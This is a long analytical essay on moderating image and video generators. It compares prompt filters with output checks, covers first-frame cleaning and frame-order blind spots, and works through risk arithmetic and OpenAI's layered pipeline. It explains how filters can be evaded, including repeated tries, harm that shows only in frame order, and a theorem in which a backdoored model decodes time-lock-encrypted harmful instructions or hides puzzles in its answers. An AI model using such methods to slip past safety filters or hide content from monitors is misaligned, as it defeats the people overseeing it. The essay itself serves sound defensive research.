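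The model can learn what "Spider-Man" means from a photograph only if something connects the name with the picture. Because its developers had trained it on other data, the captioning program may have recognised the costume and written the name in the caption.

The text encoder is the other candidate. Alkhatib and colleagues say the developers trained the denoising network from scratch, but they don't say this about the encoder. Like the encoder in *No Safe Dose*, it may already have learned from web data. It might represent "Spider Man" similarly to "red and blue suit with a web pattern", so the generator could draw the suit when given the name without having learned the name. *Opt-In Art* avoided this by using BERT, which had learned only from text. But an encoder passes on only a representation of the prompt, so the generator must have learned elsewhere how to draw webbing or a mask.

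The sampling settings probably helped. Alkhatib and colleagues used guidance scales from 10 to 20, compared with 7.5 for the open models in the Sony test. If the name "Spider Man" fits a picture of the costume only twice as well as it fits some other picture, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the odds by about 180 and a scale of 15 by about 33,000. Guidance can therefore make a weak association dominate the result, but only if the model has already learned that association.

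The random seed, which sets the starting noise, also varied between pictures. The paper shows ten pictures but doesn't report how many others the researchers made. The pictures therefore prove that the model can draw these characters, but we can't tell from them how often it does so at ordinary settings.

The model most likely learned the characters' appearance from photographs of costumes, toys and other merchandise, and the link to their names from the captions or the encoder. A developer could test the first part by finding such photographs among the 70 million pictures, removing them and retraining. Replacing the encoder with a text-only one would test whether the encoder supplies the link to the names. The paper includes neither experiment.

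### A list of characters and a judgement of similarity

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee what a model produces, for example that at most 5 percent of its pictures infringe, instead of trying to prove what it has unlearned. Their definition relies on a grading function, a person or program that scores each picture. The user chooses the grader, so the 5 percent limit covers only what that grader counts as infringement.

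Wang and colleagues had proposed a check on the generated picture in 2024, combined with steering away from any character that it detected. They define infringement by a simple inequality. A picture x infringes the rights in a character c if

L(x, X_c) < τ

where X_c is a set of genuine pictures of the character, L measures the distance between the new picture and that set, and τ is a threshold. The set X_c means that the service needs a list of protected characters with examples of each. L and τ mean that it needs a rule for how similar is too similar.

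The list is never finished, since artists invent new characters every day and most of them are not famous. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter can block Spider-Man only if it can identify him, which probably requires training it on pictures of him. Even a company that had completely removed Spider-Man from its generator would then probably need pictures of him to train its output filter.

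Similarity is even harder to judge. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and Bogen and colleagues stress that the common tests are subjective and that no formula covers all works. Copying a colour scheme may matter for one character but not for another. Small details can also be decisive. When He and colleagues wrote, anyone could use the earliest version of Mickey Mouse, which has no gloves, but not the familiar version with white gloves. As copyrights expire, the threshold for a single character can change from one year to the next.

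Human judges don't fully agree either, and instructions can make automatic ones less accurate. When He and colleagues told GPT-4V which character to look for, its agreement with the human majority fell from 82.5 to 69 percent. A service may therefore make its check less accurate if it uses a list of characters to tell the model what to look for.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would leave some cases undecided, because two identical pictures of Mickey Mouse can differ in licensing and purpose. A company may have a licence for the character it requests, and US law sometimes allows a close copy that parodies or comments on the original.

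## Video generated from a cleaned first frame

An image-to-video generator takes a picture and a text prompt and produces a short video with the picture as its first frame. A service that bans candles can edit them out of the picture, check the result and find none left. But the model generates every later frame, and candles can appear in any of them.

### How a picture becomes a video

CogVideoX, an open model that researchers often use in safety tests, can produce 49 frames, or about six seconds of video at eight frames a second. To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the video. The compression reduces height and width to an eighth each and packs four frames into one slice, according to *Dynamic View Synthesis as an Inverse Problem* (2025). The first frame gets its own slice, so 49 frames become 1 + 48/4 = 13 slices.

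In *HARU* (2026), the program compresses the user's picture, puts it in the first of 13 slots and fills the other 12 with zeros. It attaches the slots to 13 slices of random noise, and the network removes the noise from all the slices together, guided by the text. *LTX-Video* (2025) describes a more direct method, which uses the compressed picture as a noise-free first slice and starts the other slices as pure noise.

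Generating a video from its first frame is much like inpainting a photograph, except that 48 of the 49 frames are missing. A hole in a photograph usually has known pixels all around it, but the missing frames of a video have a known frame only before them. That frame determines who and what is in the scene at the start, and what happens next depends mostly on the text prompt and the generative prior.

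### Five treatments of 100 requests

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much cleaning the first frame helps. CogVideoX generated videos for 100 unsafe requests, 25 in each of four categories, under several treatments. The language model Grok-3 wrote the requests, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that also processes pictures and video, judged whether each video was harmful.

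Two treatments changed only the picture. In one, an image-editing model redrew it without the most prominent unsafe concept. In the other, an object-locating program found the concept and covered that region in grey. A third treatment, an earlier method called SAFREE, changed only the text, by steering its encoded form away from a fixed list of 15 concepts. The full ConceptGuard method treated both text and picture. The table gives the percentage of videos the judge classified as harmful.

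| Treatment | Sexual | Violence | Hate | Illegal activity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96 | 84 | 80 | 90 |
| Text only (SAFREE) | 100 | 76 | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Picture only, region covered in grey | 60 | 64 | 80 | 80 | 71 |
| Picture only, edited | 60 | 80 | 56 | 52 | 62 |
| Text and picture (ConceptGuard) | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

In one failure, the text instruction was to show a woman undressing. The editor produced a first frame in which she was clothed, and the video began that way. But the instruction remained, and the model followed it in the later frames.

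With only 100 videos per treatment, some of these differences could be chance. For a rate p measured on n videos, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is about 6 points for a rate of 10 or 90 percent and 9.5 points for a rate of 62 percent. For a difference between two of the totals, it is 10 to 13 points. Editing the picture lowered the rate from 90 to 62 percent, and treating the text as well lowered it to 10 percent. Both drops are well outside the margin. The 9-point gap between editing and grey covering is within it, and SAFREE's 10-point improvement is borderline. For a rate in a single category, with 25 videos, the margin can be almost 20 points.

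Grey covering seems to have had no effect on hate and illegal activity, where the rates were about the same as with no treatment. Many of the concepts in these categories, such as tax evasion and bribery, don't correspond to any region of a picture that a program could cover.

### How the full method works

The method first checks the request for unsafe concepts. CLIP turns the picture and the text into lists of 768 numbers each. A small network combines the two lists, so that the picture and the text can each affect how the other is interpreted, and scores the result against 200 unsafe concepts. If the highest score passes a threshold, the 15 highest-scoring concepts go on to the next stage.

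That stage changes the encoded text but not its wording. Each word of the prompt is a list of numbers t, which we can picture as an arrow. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of an arrow lying in the directions of the 15 concepts, the cleaned word is

t_safe = t − P·t

For example, in two dimensions, if a word is (3, 4) and the unsafe concept points along the first axis, then P·t is (3, 0) and the cleaned word is (0, 4). The program cleans only words that lie unusually close to the concepts, meaning that their remainder after cleaning would be more than 2 percent shorter than the average remainder for the other words. CogVideoX receives the cleaned words for about the first 13 denoising steps, to set the direction of the video, and the original words after that. The image-editing model also redraws the first frame to remove the top concept.

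The method had to identify the right concepts to work well. As a control, Ma, Cai and colleagues treated both the text and the picture using 15 concepts drawn at random from a single category. This left 60 to 68 percent of the videos harmful, about the same as editing the picture alone. Random concepts didn't help much even when their category matched the request. With random concepts from the violence category, 80 percent of violent requests still produced harmful videos, compared with 16 percent with the full method.

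Nobody tested the full method's text treatment by itself, so we don't know how much of the drop to 10 percent required the edited picture. SAFREE leaves the picture alone, but it also uses a fixed list of concepts, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the effect of editing the picture.

### The request was still in the text

The 62 percent result is mainly an example of route (b), because the text still asked for the prohibited content and anyone who read it could have found the problem. The generative prior supplied the details of the motion. The figure therefore does not measure how often a generator restores what an editor removed.

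The experiment is good evidence for thorough input moderation. The full method works only on the text and the picture, yet it prevented about eight out of nine harmful videos. A service could also use the first stage alone and refuse the requests it flags. That stage classified 97.6 percent of test inputs correctly. For unsafe pictures with safe texts, its accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for separate text and picture checks. All the checkers that used the text were least accurate on this combination. Similarly, the editing services in EditSafetyBench reacted less to unsafe pictures than to harmful instructions.

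The ten videos that remained harmful come closer to testing the prior, but their harmful content could have other causes. The cleaning may have been incomplete, and the original words came back after the early steps. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some of the videos. All 100 requests were unsafe, so the experiment can't show how often the judge would flag a video made from a harmless request.

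### One frame, two videos

A check on the first frame can correctly judge the image harmless and still not prevent a harmful video, because the video also depends on the text prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of hands next to a knife. It leads to a cooking video if the text is about chopping vegetables, but to a video of self-harm if the text says the person turns the knife on themselves.

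The danger is clear from the text in this case, so a prompt filter could catch it. It isn't clear from the text in another of their examples, where a user uploads a picture of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of "these two people" hugging. The picture and the request are both ordinary, but together they would produce a video of real politicians doing something they never did.

SafeGen-Bench contains 392 picture-text pairs in ten categories. GPT-4o wrote the texts to produce a harmful video from each picture, and people then revised them, so the pairs don't represent typical requests. The researchers tested a text filter and a picture filter separately and report a failure rate of 80 percent across seven of the categories. They did not test a filter that checks both inputs.

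They also scored videos from five models on a scale from 0 (safe) to 100. CogVideoX averaged 44.5, while Gen-3 Turbo, a commercial model from Runway, averaged 17.1. Some of that difference comes from Runway's filters, but Gen-3 Turbo was also worse at following instructions and struggled with a harmless request for a woman dancing. A model with that weakness will also fail at some harmful requests, but this will probably stop limiting harmful output as video models improve.

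### Prohibited scenes that nobody described

In tests, video models have also filled in prohibited events between the harmless moments a prompt describes (Chen, Ying and colleagues, *Two Frames Matter*, 2026).

Better evidence about ordinary users comes from *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 130 requests for ordinary footage on three risky subjects: an amateur boxing match, a slaughterhouse line filmed for a report on the food industry, and a life drawing class. They generated the videos with Self-Forcing, a small open model that works from text alone. Automatic detectors found harmful content in 23.8 percent of the videos (95 percent interval: 17 to 32 percent). They also found it in 2.7 percent of videos from 225 everyday requests, which the researchers regard as the detectors' false-alarm rate.

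Generating video from a cleaned first frame is route (c), and its conditional risk is considerable, although the researchers chose subjects they expected to cause trouble. Not every service would ban the results, since some allow a bloody nose in a boxing match or a nude model in an art class.

A prompt filter does poorly here. The study's filter, a language model that decided whether to refuse each request, blocked 27 of the 130 requests (20.8 percent). Of the videos, 31 were harmful. If the filter's decisions were unrelated to whether the videos were harmful, it would have missed about 25 of those 31 and blocked about 20 requests whose videos were harmless.

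### Checking one frame at a time

An output check for video could apply a picture checker to each frame and block the video if any frame fails. This would catch anything a single frame can show, but it would miss content that is prohibited only because of the order in which things happen.

Suppose a service bans videos of theft, and a video consists of three frames:

(A) A man stands beside a café table, where a wallet lies next to its sleeping owner.

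(B) The man's hand is on the wallet.

(C) The man is holding the wallet, and the table is empty.

Three frames, A, B and C, show a man stealing a wallet when played in that order and returning it when played in reverse. Suppose the checker gives the frames risk scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and blocks a video if its highest score is above 0.45. It passes both videos, because the highest score is 0.3 in either order. If the service lowers the threshold to 0.25 to block the theft, it also blocks the video of the man returning the wallet.

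Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove this in general. For a video V with frames f₁ to f_T and a checker that gives each frame a score s, the video's score is

b(V) = max(s(f₁), …, s(f_T))

Shuffling the frames changes the order of the scores but not the largest one, so b is the same for the video and every shuffled version of it. The proof also works for an average, or any other way of combining the frames that ignores their order. So no threshold can block the harmful order and pass the harmless one, however good the checker is at judging single pictures.

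Checkers that process a whole video at once could in principle do better, but some hardly use the order of the frames. The researchers tested X-CLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a text, on 168 clips of real actions. The average score was 0.2429 for the original clips and 0.2430 for the same clips with their frames shuffled.

People use the order of frames when judging whether a video is harmful. In one experiment, 110 participants rated 61 generated clips that a language model had judged harmful and that had passed a frame-by-frame check. Each participant saw only one version of the clips, and a clip counted as blocked when its harm rating was above 50 out of 100. Participants blocked 70.6 percent of the clips in their original order, 16.0 percent when the frames were shuffled, 12.9 percent when the clips ran backwards and 9.8 percent when they saw a single frame. They blocked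 about 5 percent of harmless clips. The rates for harmful clips apply only to clips chosen because frame checking had failed on them.

The researchers gave the open model LTX-Video 52 benchmark prompts for actions that are harmful only as a sequence, and generated four videos from each. Of these 208 videos, 12.5 percent passed a check of eight frames but were classified as harmful by the language model. The researchers also tested 71 prompts in which the harm depends on a less direct connection between elements. None of the resulting 284 videos both passed the frame check and was classified as harmful.

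The eight-frame check misses some harmful videos because it samples too few frames. Across all the prompts and wordings in the study, 107 harmful videos passed it. Scoring all 97 frames caught 35 of these, but the other 72 passed on every frame. The researchers set the threshold using only 30 harmless clips, and another checker or threshold would give somewhat different numbers.

A checker that receives the frames in order can recover some of what is missing. It may not need many frames, because participants who saw only eight stills from each clip blocked 59.8 percent of the clips. But the language model judge used the order less than people did. It labeled 54 percent of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of participants did so for only 11 percent.

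### The cost of checking video

A four-second clip in that study had 97 frames, so checking every frame takes 97 times the work of checking one picture. Checking while the video is still forming is also slow, because the program first has to turn the compressed slices back into frames. For the larger version of CogVideoX, this takes about four seconds on a powerful graphics processor, about as long as one denoising step, according to *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026). A check after every step would therefore roughly double the generation time, not counting the time needed to examine the frames.

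*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) saves time by examining closely only the videos that need it. A quick classifier checks each video in 0.04 seconds. If it is less than 90 percent confident, a language model then reasons about the video for about 5 seconds. The average time is 1.76 seconds per video, which implies that about a third of the videos go to the language model. On AI-generated test videos, the average accuracy across seven categories was 76.7 percent, the same as when the language model examined every video. The classifier alone reached 73.1 percent.

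Average accuracy doesn't show how often a model would wrongly block safe videos. SafeLens labeled 20.5 percent of the safe videos unsafe, compared with 12.4 percent for the quick classifier and 9.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had a much lower average accuracy, 59.1 percent, because it missed most of the abuse and misinformation. A service that chose SafeLens over GPT-5.4 for its higher accuracy would also refuse about twice as many harmless videos.

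Some generators stream a video in short chunks while they are still generating the rest, so a check of the finished video comes too late. Cao, Ding and colleagues therefore count the harmful frames that viewers see before the service stops the stream. Their test streams had 81 frames in seven chunks. A small program called a guard uses the generator's internal activity to choose which chunks a slower video checker should examine. This activity already exists, so reading it adds almost no computation. The table shows the results for 599 streams, with the harmful frames averaged over the 374 that came from unsafe requests.

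| Check | Harmful frames shown per unsafe stream | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Randomly chosen chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Chunks chosen by the guard | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |

Choosing frames well prevented most of the harm, while checking about the same number at random prevented little. However, the guard's advantage over a full check is smaller in seconds than in frames. Checking one chunk takes 0.32 seconds, so a full check of a harmless stream takes about 2.3 seconds, compared with 13.1 seconds to generate it. A service that can generate video probably has enough compute to check all of it with a checker this fast.

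In this test, a prompt filter outperformed all of these checks. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and none of the harmless ones, and the detectors flagged nothing in the eight streams it let through. Every unsafe request described the desired content directly, which is the easiest case for input moderation.

The results were different for 509 requests that never named the harm, including the 130 on risky subjects. With no check, viewers saw an average of 7.91 harmful frames. The guard reduced this to 3.26, but an ordinary picture checker that examined two frames per second reduced it further, to 2.08. The picture checker examined about twice as many frames as the guard and took four times as long in the main test. Cao, Ding and colleagues explain that harm a generator adds unasked is mostly visible in a single frame. Blood on a boxer's face, for example, looks the same whatever order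 the frames are in. A simple frame check may therefore catch much of the harm in route (c), while the order of frames matters more when someone has requested a harmful sequence of actions.

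## What a prompt filter can know: a calculation and a theorem

A prompt filter that refused all 130 ordinary requests about boxing, slaughterhouses and life drawing would have stopped the 31 harmful videos along with 99 harmless ones. To do better, a filter has to find differences between the requests that predict which videos will be harmful.

### Conditional risk

Let c be everything the user submits, and let H be the event that the generator produces something the rules prohibit. The conditional risk of c is

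r(c) = P(H | c)

For a given generator, this is the share of prohibited pictures among a very large number generated from the same input. If the service passes c, it should expect r(c) prohibited pictures from it. If the service blocks c, the chance that it has wrongly blocked someone is 1 − r(c). Over many requests, the expected totals are

prohibited pictures let through = Σ r(c), summed over the inputs it passes

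wrongful blocks = Σ (1 − r(c)), summed over the inputs it blocks

A filter based only on c can do no better than block the inputs with the highest r(c). Suppose it blocks a request with a risk of 0.1 and passes one with a risk of 0.3. Swapping the two decisions lowers both totals by 0.2. When no such swap remains, the filter blocks everything above some level of risk, and the operator can only choose that level.

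### Harmless-looking prompts and low-risk prompts

Many prompt filters don't try to estimate r(c). *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the common design as a formula. The filter discards a prompt p if, for any prompt p* on a fixed list of unsafe prompts,

S(f(p), f(p*)) < τ

Here, f turns a prompt into a list of numbers, S measures how far apart two such lists are, and τ is a threshold. The filter therefore tests whether a prompt resembles a known bad one. The formula does not depend on what the generator tends to produce.

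Prompts that look harmless, like "japanese body" or "videogame, plumber", can have a high risk. A prompt's risk can also be lower than it looks. Friedrich and colleagues repeatedly ran prompts from a mostly adversarial set, and more than half of those prompts never produced an unsafe picture.

An operator can measure r(c) by generating pictures and counting the prohibited ones, but measuring a low risk takes many pictures. If the risk is 0.001, a batch of 16 will contain nothing prohibited 98 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a prompt's risk is below 0.001, the operator must generate about 3,000 pictures and find none prohibited, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Each new prompt that users type would need its own test.

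### One million requests

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, each for one picture. The conditional risk is 0.001 for 990,000 of them and 0.3 for the other 10,000. The higher figure is plausible because it is close to the rate for the boxing, slaughterhouse and life drawing videos.

With no checks, the large group produces 990,000 × 0.001 = 990 prohibited pictures and the risky group produces 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000, for a total of 3,990. The other 996,010 pictures are acceptable.

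Suppose the prompt filter always identifies which group a request belongs to, and blocks the risky group. It prevents 3,000 prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 7,000 requests. The 990 prohibited pictures from the large group still get through.

Now suppose that the service has no prompt filter but an output check with a recall of 90 percent, which also blocks 1 percent of acceptable pictures by mistake. It misses a tenth of 3,990, or 399, and wrongly blocks 1 percent of 996,010, or about 9,960. (The 90 percent is invented too, though OpenAI has published measured recall figures for its own image pipeline.)

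With both measures, the output check receives only the large group's pictures. It misses 99 of the 990 that it should block and wrongly blocks about 9,890 others, for a total of about 16,890 wrongful blocks.

| Policy | Prohibited pictures let through | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 3,990 | 0 |
| Prompt filter blocks the risky group | 990 | 7,000 |
| Output check on every picture | 399 | 9,960 |
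| Prompt filter and output check | 99 | 16,890 |
| Output check on the risky group only | 1,290 | 70 |

The prompt filter in this example makes no mistakes about risk, but it still can't get below 990 prohibited pictures without an unreasonable number of wrongful blocks. To match the output check's 399, it would have to refuse another 591,000 requests from the large group, raising its wrongful blocks to about 597,000. It would wrongly block 999 requests for each prohibited picture it prevented in that group, compared with 2.3 in the risky group.

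The filter is also less useful once the output check is in place, because the output check already catches most of the risky group's prohibited pictures. Adding the filter then prevents only 300 more prohibited pictures and causes 6,930 more wrongful blocks, or about 23 for each picture prevented.

In the table's last row, the filter sorts requests instead of refusing them, and the service checks only the pictures from the risky group. This lets through 300 more prohibited pictures than blocking the group would, but there are 70 wrongful blocks instead of 7,000, and the output check examines 10,000 pictures instead of a million. The number of wrongful blocks would probably be higher than 70, because acceptable pictures from risky prompts are more likely to be borderline and the check would make more mistakes on them. Even if it wrongly blocked 10 percent of them, there would be only 700 wrongful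 blocks.

The ranking changes quickly with the numbers. If the output check has a recall of 70 percent, it lets through 1,197 prohibited pictures and still wrongly blocks 9,960 acceptable ones, so the prompt filter does better on both counts. If its recall stays at 90 percent but it blocks only 0.5 percent of acceptable pictures, the wrongful blocks fall to 4,980 and the output check does better on both. If the large group's risk is 0.0001, the prompt filter again does better, letting through 99 prohibited pictures compared with the output check's 310.

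The number of prohibited pictures a prompt filter lets through depends on how much of the total risk comes from prompts it can pick out. In the original example that share is 3,000 out of 3,990, or 75 percent, which is in effect the filter's recall. An output check lets through fewer prohibited pictures only if its recall is higher. The prompt filter may be hard to beat on a service that mostly receives explicit requests for prohibited content, as it was for the plainly unsafe requests in the streaming test.

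### Fifty tries with the same prompt

Users can also submit the same prompt again. If the verdict of a filter depends only on the text, a prompt that passes once will pass every time, while the generator starts from new noise on each try. The chance of at least one prohibited picture in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 0.02 and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. An output check with 90 percent recall reduces the risk per try to 0.002 and the chance over 50 tries to about 9.5 percent. A user needs 35 tries for an even chance without the check and 347 with it.

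The 9.5 percent figure depends on the check's misses being independent, which they may not be. Suppose it misses a picture because it doesn't recognise a row of digits that stands for a censored date. It will then miss every picture with those digits, and the chance for that prompt stays at 64 percent. An average recall of 90 percent could mean 90 percent for every prompt, or 100 percent for nine prompts and zero for the tenth. In the second case, a user who keeps varying the wording can find the tenth prompt and reuse it.

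The output check gives the service information about a prompt that isn't in the prompt's text. If the service refuses a prompt after the first picture it catches, the user succeeds only if the check misses the first prohibited picture. Assuming independence, this lowers the user's chance of success over 50 tries from 9.5 to 6.4 percent, a modest gain that requires almost no extra work.

### Predicting what the generator will draw

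A defender of input moderation could reasonably reply that a filter should predict the picture, and part of that is easy. A service with an output check has a record of which prompts led to prohibited pictures, and it could train a small text classifier on that record. The classifier would estimate r(c) itself instead of resemblance to a list. It would only need to predict whether nudity, for example, is likely, not every detail of the picture.

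But the prompt filter in the example with a million requests already had a perfect estimate of r(c). To predict which picture a prompt will produce this time, a program also needs the starting noise and some way to work out what the generator will make of it. A program that runs a full copy of the generator on the same noise and inspects the result predicts perfectly, but it is effectively an output check. Running the copy on different noise takes no less computation and is much less informative. For a prompt with a risk of 0.02, ten trial pictures would all be acceptable 82 percent of the time.

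There are options in between. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, let the generator begin and examine its internal activity at a few early steps. They compare the network's response with the prompt to its response without it, and small detectors for each unsafe concept estimate the risk from the difference. The method needs no decoded picture and no change to the generator. It had the best overall results in a comparison with six baselines on five generators, with each method set to flag 5 percent of safe inputs by mistake. (At that setting, the invented service would wrongly block almost 50,000 requests.)

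This method saves computation by stopping a picture early, but it works only while the generator is running and only for someone with access to the generator's internals. Yamamoto and colleagues found that additions such as clothing tend to become readable late, so the method may also be better at detecting what the user requested than what the generator adds. Li and colleagues tested their method on four collections of adversarial prompts and two general collections of explicit content, so their results don't establish how well it works on innocent prompts.

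The more a predictor gets right, the more of the generator's knowledge and computation it tends to need. There are exceptions, because some generators' behavior is so simple that a short list of phrases would predict it. For other models, there is a proof that a predictor that uses little compute can fail completely.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study language models guarded by separate filters. They assume a source of innocent prompts, G, such as the ordinary traffic of a popular chatbot. The prompts must be varied enough, and the filter must pass nearly all of them, since otherwise it could refuse everything. While training the filter, its developers can try any prompts on the model. Once in use, the filter has no access to the model's weights and must run much faster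 than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

They prove that for any such G there is a language model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts G′ with three properties:

(i) Prompts from G′ lead M′ to produce harmful output.

(ii) On prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary model M.

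(iii) No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G appreciably better than by guessing.

Such a filter can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt in the time it has, so it has to pass both or refuse both. The conditional risk r(c) can still be high for one prompt and close to zero for another.

The "much faster" condition restricts which filters the theorem covers. If solving the puzzle in the proof takes t steps, the filter must take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the paper does not specify. If ε were one half and t were a million, the limit would be about a thousand steps. A filter allowed half as much computation as the model could fall outside the theorem.

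### How the proof works

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The kind used here goes back to Rivest, Shamir and Wagner in 1996. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, picks a starting number r (not the risk from before), and sets the task of squaring r over and over, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

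With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, the successive remainders after division by 33 are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide the exponent, 2⁵ = 32, by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 and keep the remainder, 12. Then 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves 4 after division by 33. This shortcut saves no work here, but with primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the maker finishes quickly while everyone else has to do all t squarings. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can speed this up much without the primes, even with many computers working in parallel.

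The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together form a string of bits that looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. (Some extra steps disguise n, which would otherwise be recognisable as a product of two primes.)

The attacker then turns these bits into an innocent-looking prompt. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word, and the attacker uses the bits instead. If G starts half of its prompts with "please" and half with "kindly", for example, a 0 gives "please" and a 1 gives "kindly", and the next bits determine the next words. Because the bits look random, the prompts look like any others from G. When the choices are not equally likely, the procedure carries unused randomness over to the next word, so no bits are lost.

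M′ reverses this process by recovering the bits that produced the words, doing the t squarings and decrypting the result. If the result is on its list of harmful instructions, M′ follows it. Otherwise, it answers the prompt normally. The filter can recover the same bits, but it doesn't have time for the squarings, and without them it can't distinguish an encrypted instruction from random noise.

The theorem concerns an attacker who constructs special prompts and a model that contains a decoder for them. The harmful instruction is already in the prompt, so this is an extreme case of route (a), and the generative prior adds nothing that the attacker didn't ask for. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a generator will add details nobody requested, such as candles on a birthday cake, and it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

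Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived, but reply that flaws which looked equally artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will stop every attack on a model nobody understands. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that safety can't be achieved with external filters, because the theorem shows only that such filters fail for some models. The construction would probably also work for an image generator with a decoder in front of it, since image prompts are text too, but the paper doesn't prove this.

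Two extensions cover stronger kinds of input moderation. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't detect the prompts unless it can break the encryption. Rewriting the prompts may not stop the attack either. Some watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a text, survive a certain amount of editing. If the attacker's prompts carry such a mark and the model responds to it, a rewriter limited to that amount of editing will leave the attack intact. Larger changes might destroy the mark, but they might also change what an ordinary user asked for.

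### Whether the cryptographic assumption still holds

The formal proof assumes that repeated squaring is slow for anyone who can't factor n, the kind of number RSA encryption uses. Several results from late 2026 have changed what is known about cryptography, so the assumption needs checking.

The most widely discussed result, an attack that the AI company Anthropic published on 30 November, doesn't affect it. The attack targets some encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It requires a quantum computer and works on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser (2026),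 a coauthor of the theorem, makes the same two points in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*.

Lattice-based time-lock puzzles exist, but Ball and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether their theorem works with them. The question matters in the long run because a large quantum computer could break the RSA version.

Advances in factoring are more relevant, since anyone who factors n gets the attacker's shortcut. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cheaper way to factor RSA numbers of 1,024 bits, while those of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The theorem still holds because the attacker can choose a longer n.

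On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were unrelated to the lattice papers but did not name the algorithms, so we don't know from the announcement whether RSA is among them. If factoring were easy, this proof would fail. The version with a shared secret key does not depend on factoring, since it needs only functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

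### Output filters in the same paper

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that examine the model's output. This theorem holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build.

The proof moves the puzzle from the prompt to the answer. The model hides the puzzle in its choice of words, and an answer counts as harmful if the solution is a harmful message. No efficient filter can solve the puzzle, so none can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The paper's more realistic example of harm that is difficult to judge is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

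Most of the prohibited pictures in the cases above are different, because a program can detect nudity or blood without solving a puzzle, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an attacker hid a request for a nude picture in an innocent-looking prompt and the generator decoded it. The theorem would rule out a fast prompt filter that reliably caught the request, but an ordinary nudity classifier could still catch the picture.

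Pictures whose harm depends on a local meaning, a licence or a person's consent are harder for an output check to judge. The check usually lacks the necessary information, which more computing power would not supply, and the theorem doesn't cover this problem.

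## OpenAI's image pipeline measured layer by layer

The calculation for a service with a million requests showed that recall decides whether a prompt filter or an output check lets through fewer prohibited pictures, but the figures in it were invented. OpenAI published measured figures in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the risks and safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator it released that April. The card gives the number of prohibited pictures that each layer of checks would have caught by itself.

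### The layers and the grader

Safety classifiers first check each request and block it if they detect a policy violation. If the request passes, a second model checks everything that goes into the generator, including uploaded pictures, and stops the process if any of it breaks the rules. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model because the company trained it to reason about content policies.

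The results cover a "prompt layer", which is a prompt filter, and an "image layer", which is the safety reasoning model. OpenAI uses the image layer's score to show how well the model detects bad pictures, so the score is close to the recall of an output check. The card doesn't specify whether the model could read the prompt while judging the picture. If it could, the text may have helped it catch some of the bad pictures.

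OpenAI wrote the test prompts to produce violations in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the picture as a violation if the consensus was that it broke policy. Ten judgements reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If the grader and the safety reasoning model both fail to recognise a row of digits that stands for a censored date, the picture isn't counted as a violation and the measured recall is too high. The card also doesn't define "consensus". If all ten judgements had to agree, the count includes only clear violations, which are probably easier to catch.

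### 685 prohibited pictures

In the standard mode, which OpenAI also calls instant mode, the grader found violations in 685 of 3,112 images. The prompt layer would have caught 529 of them and the image layer 598. At least one of the two would have caught 658. The number caught by both follows from these three figures:

529 + 598 − 658 = 469

That leaves 129 that only the image layer caught, 60 that only the prompt layer caught, and 27 that neither did.

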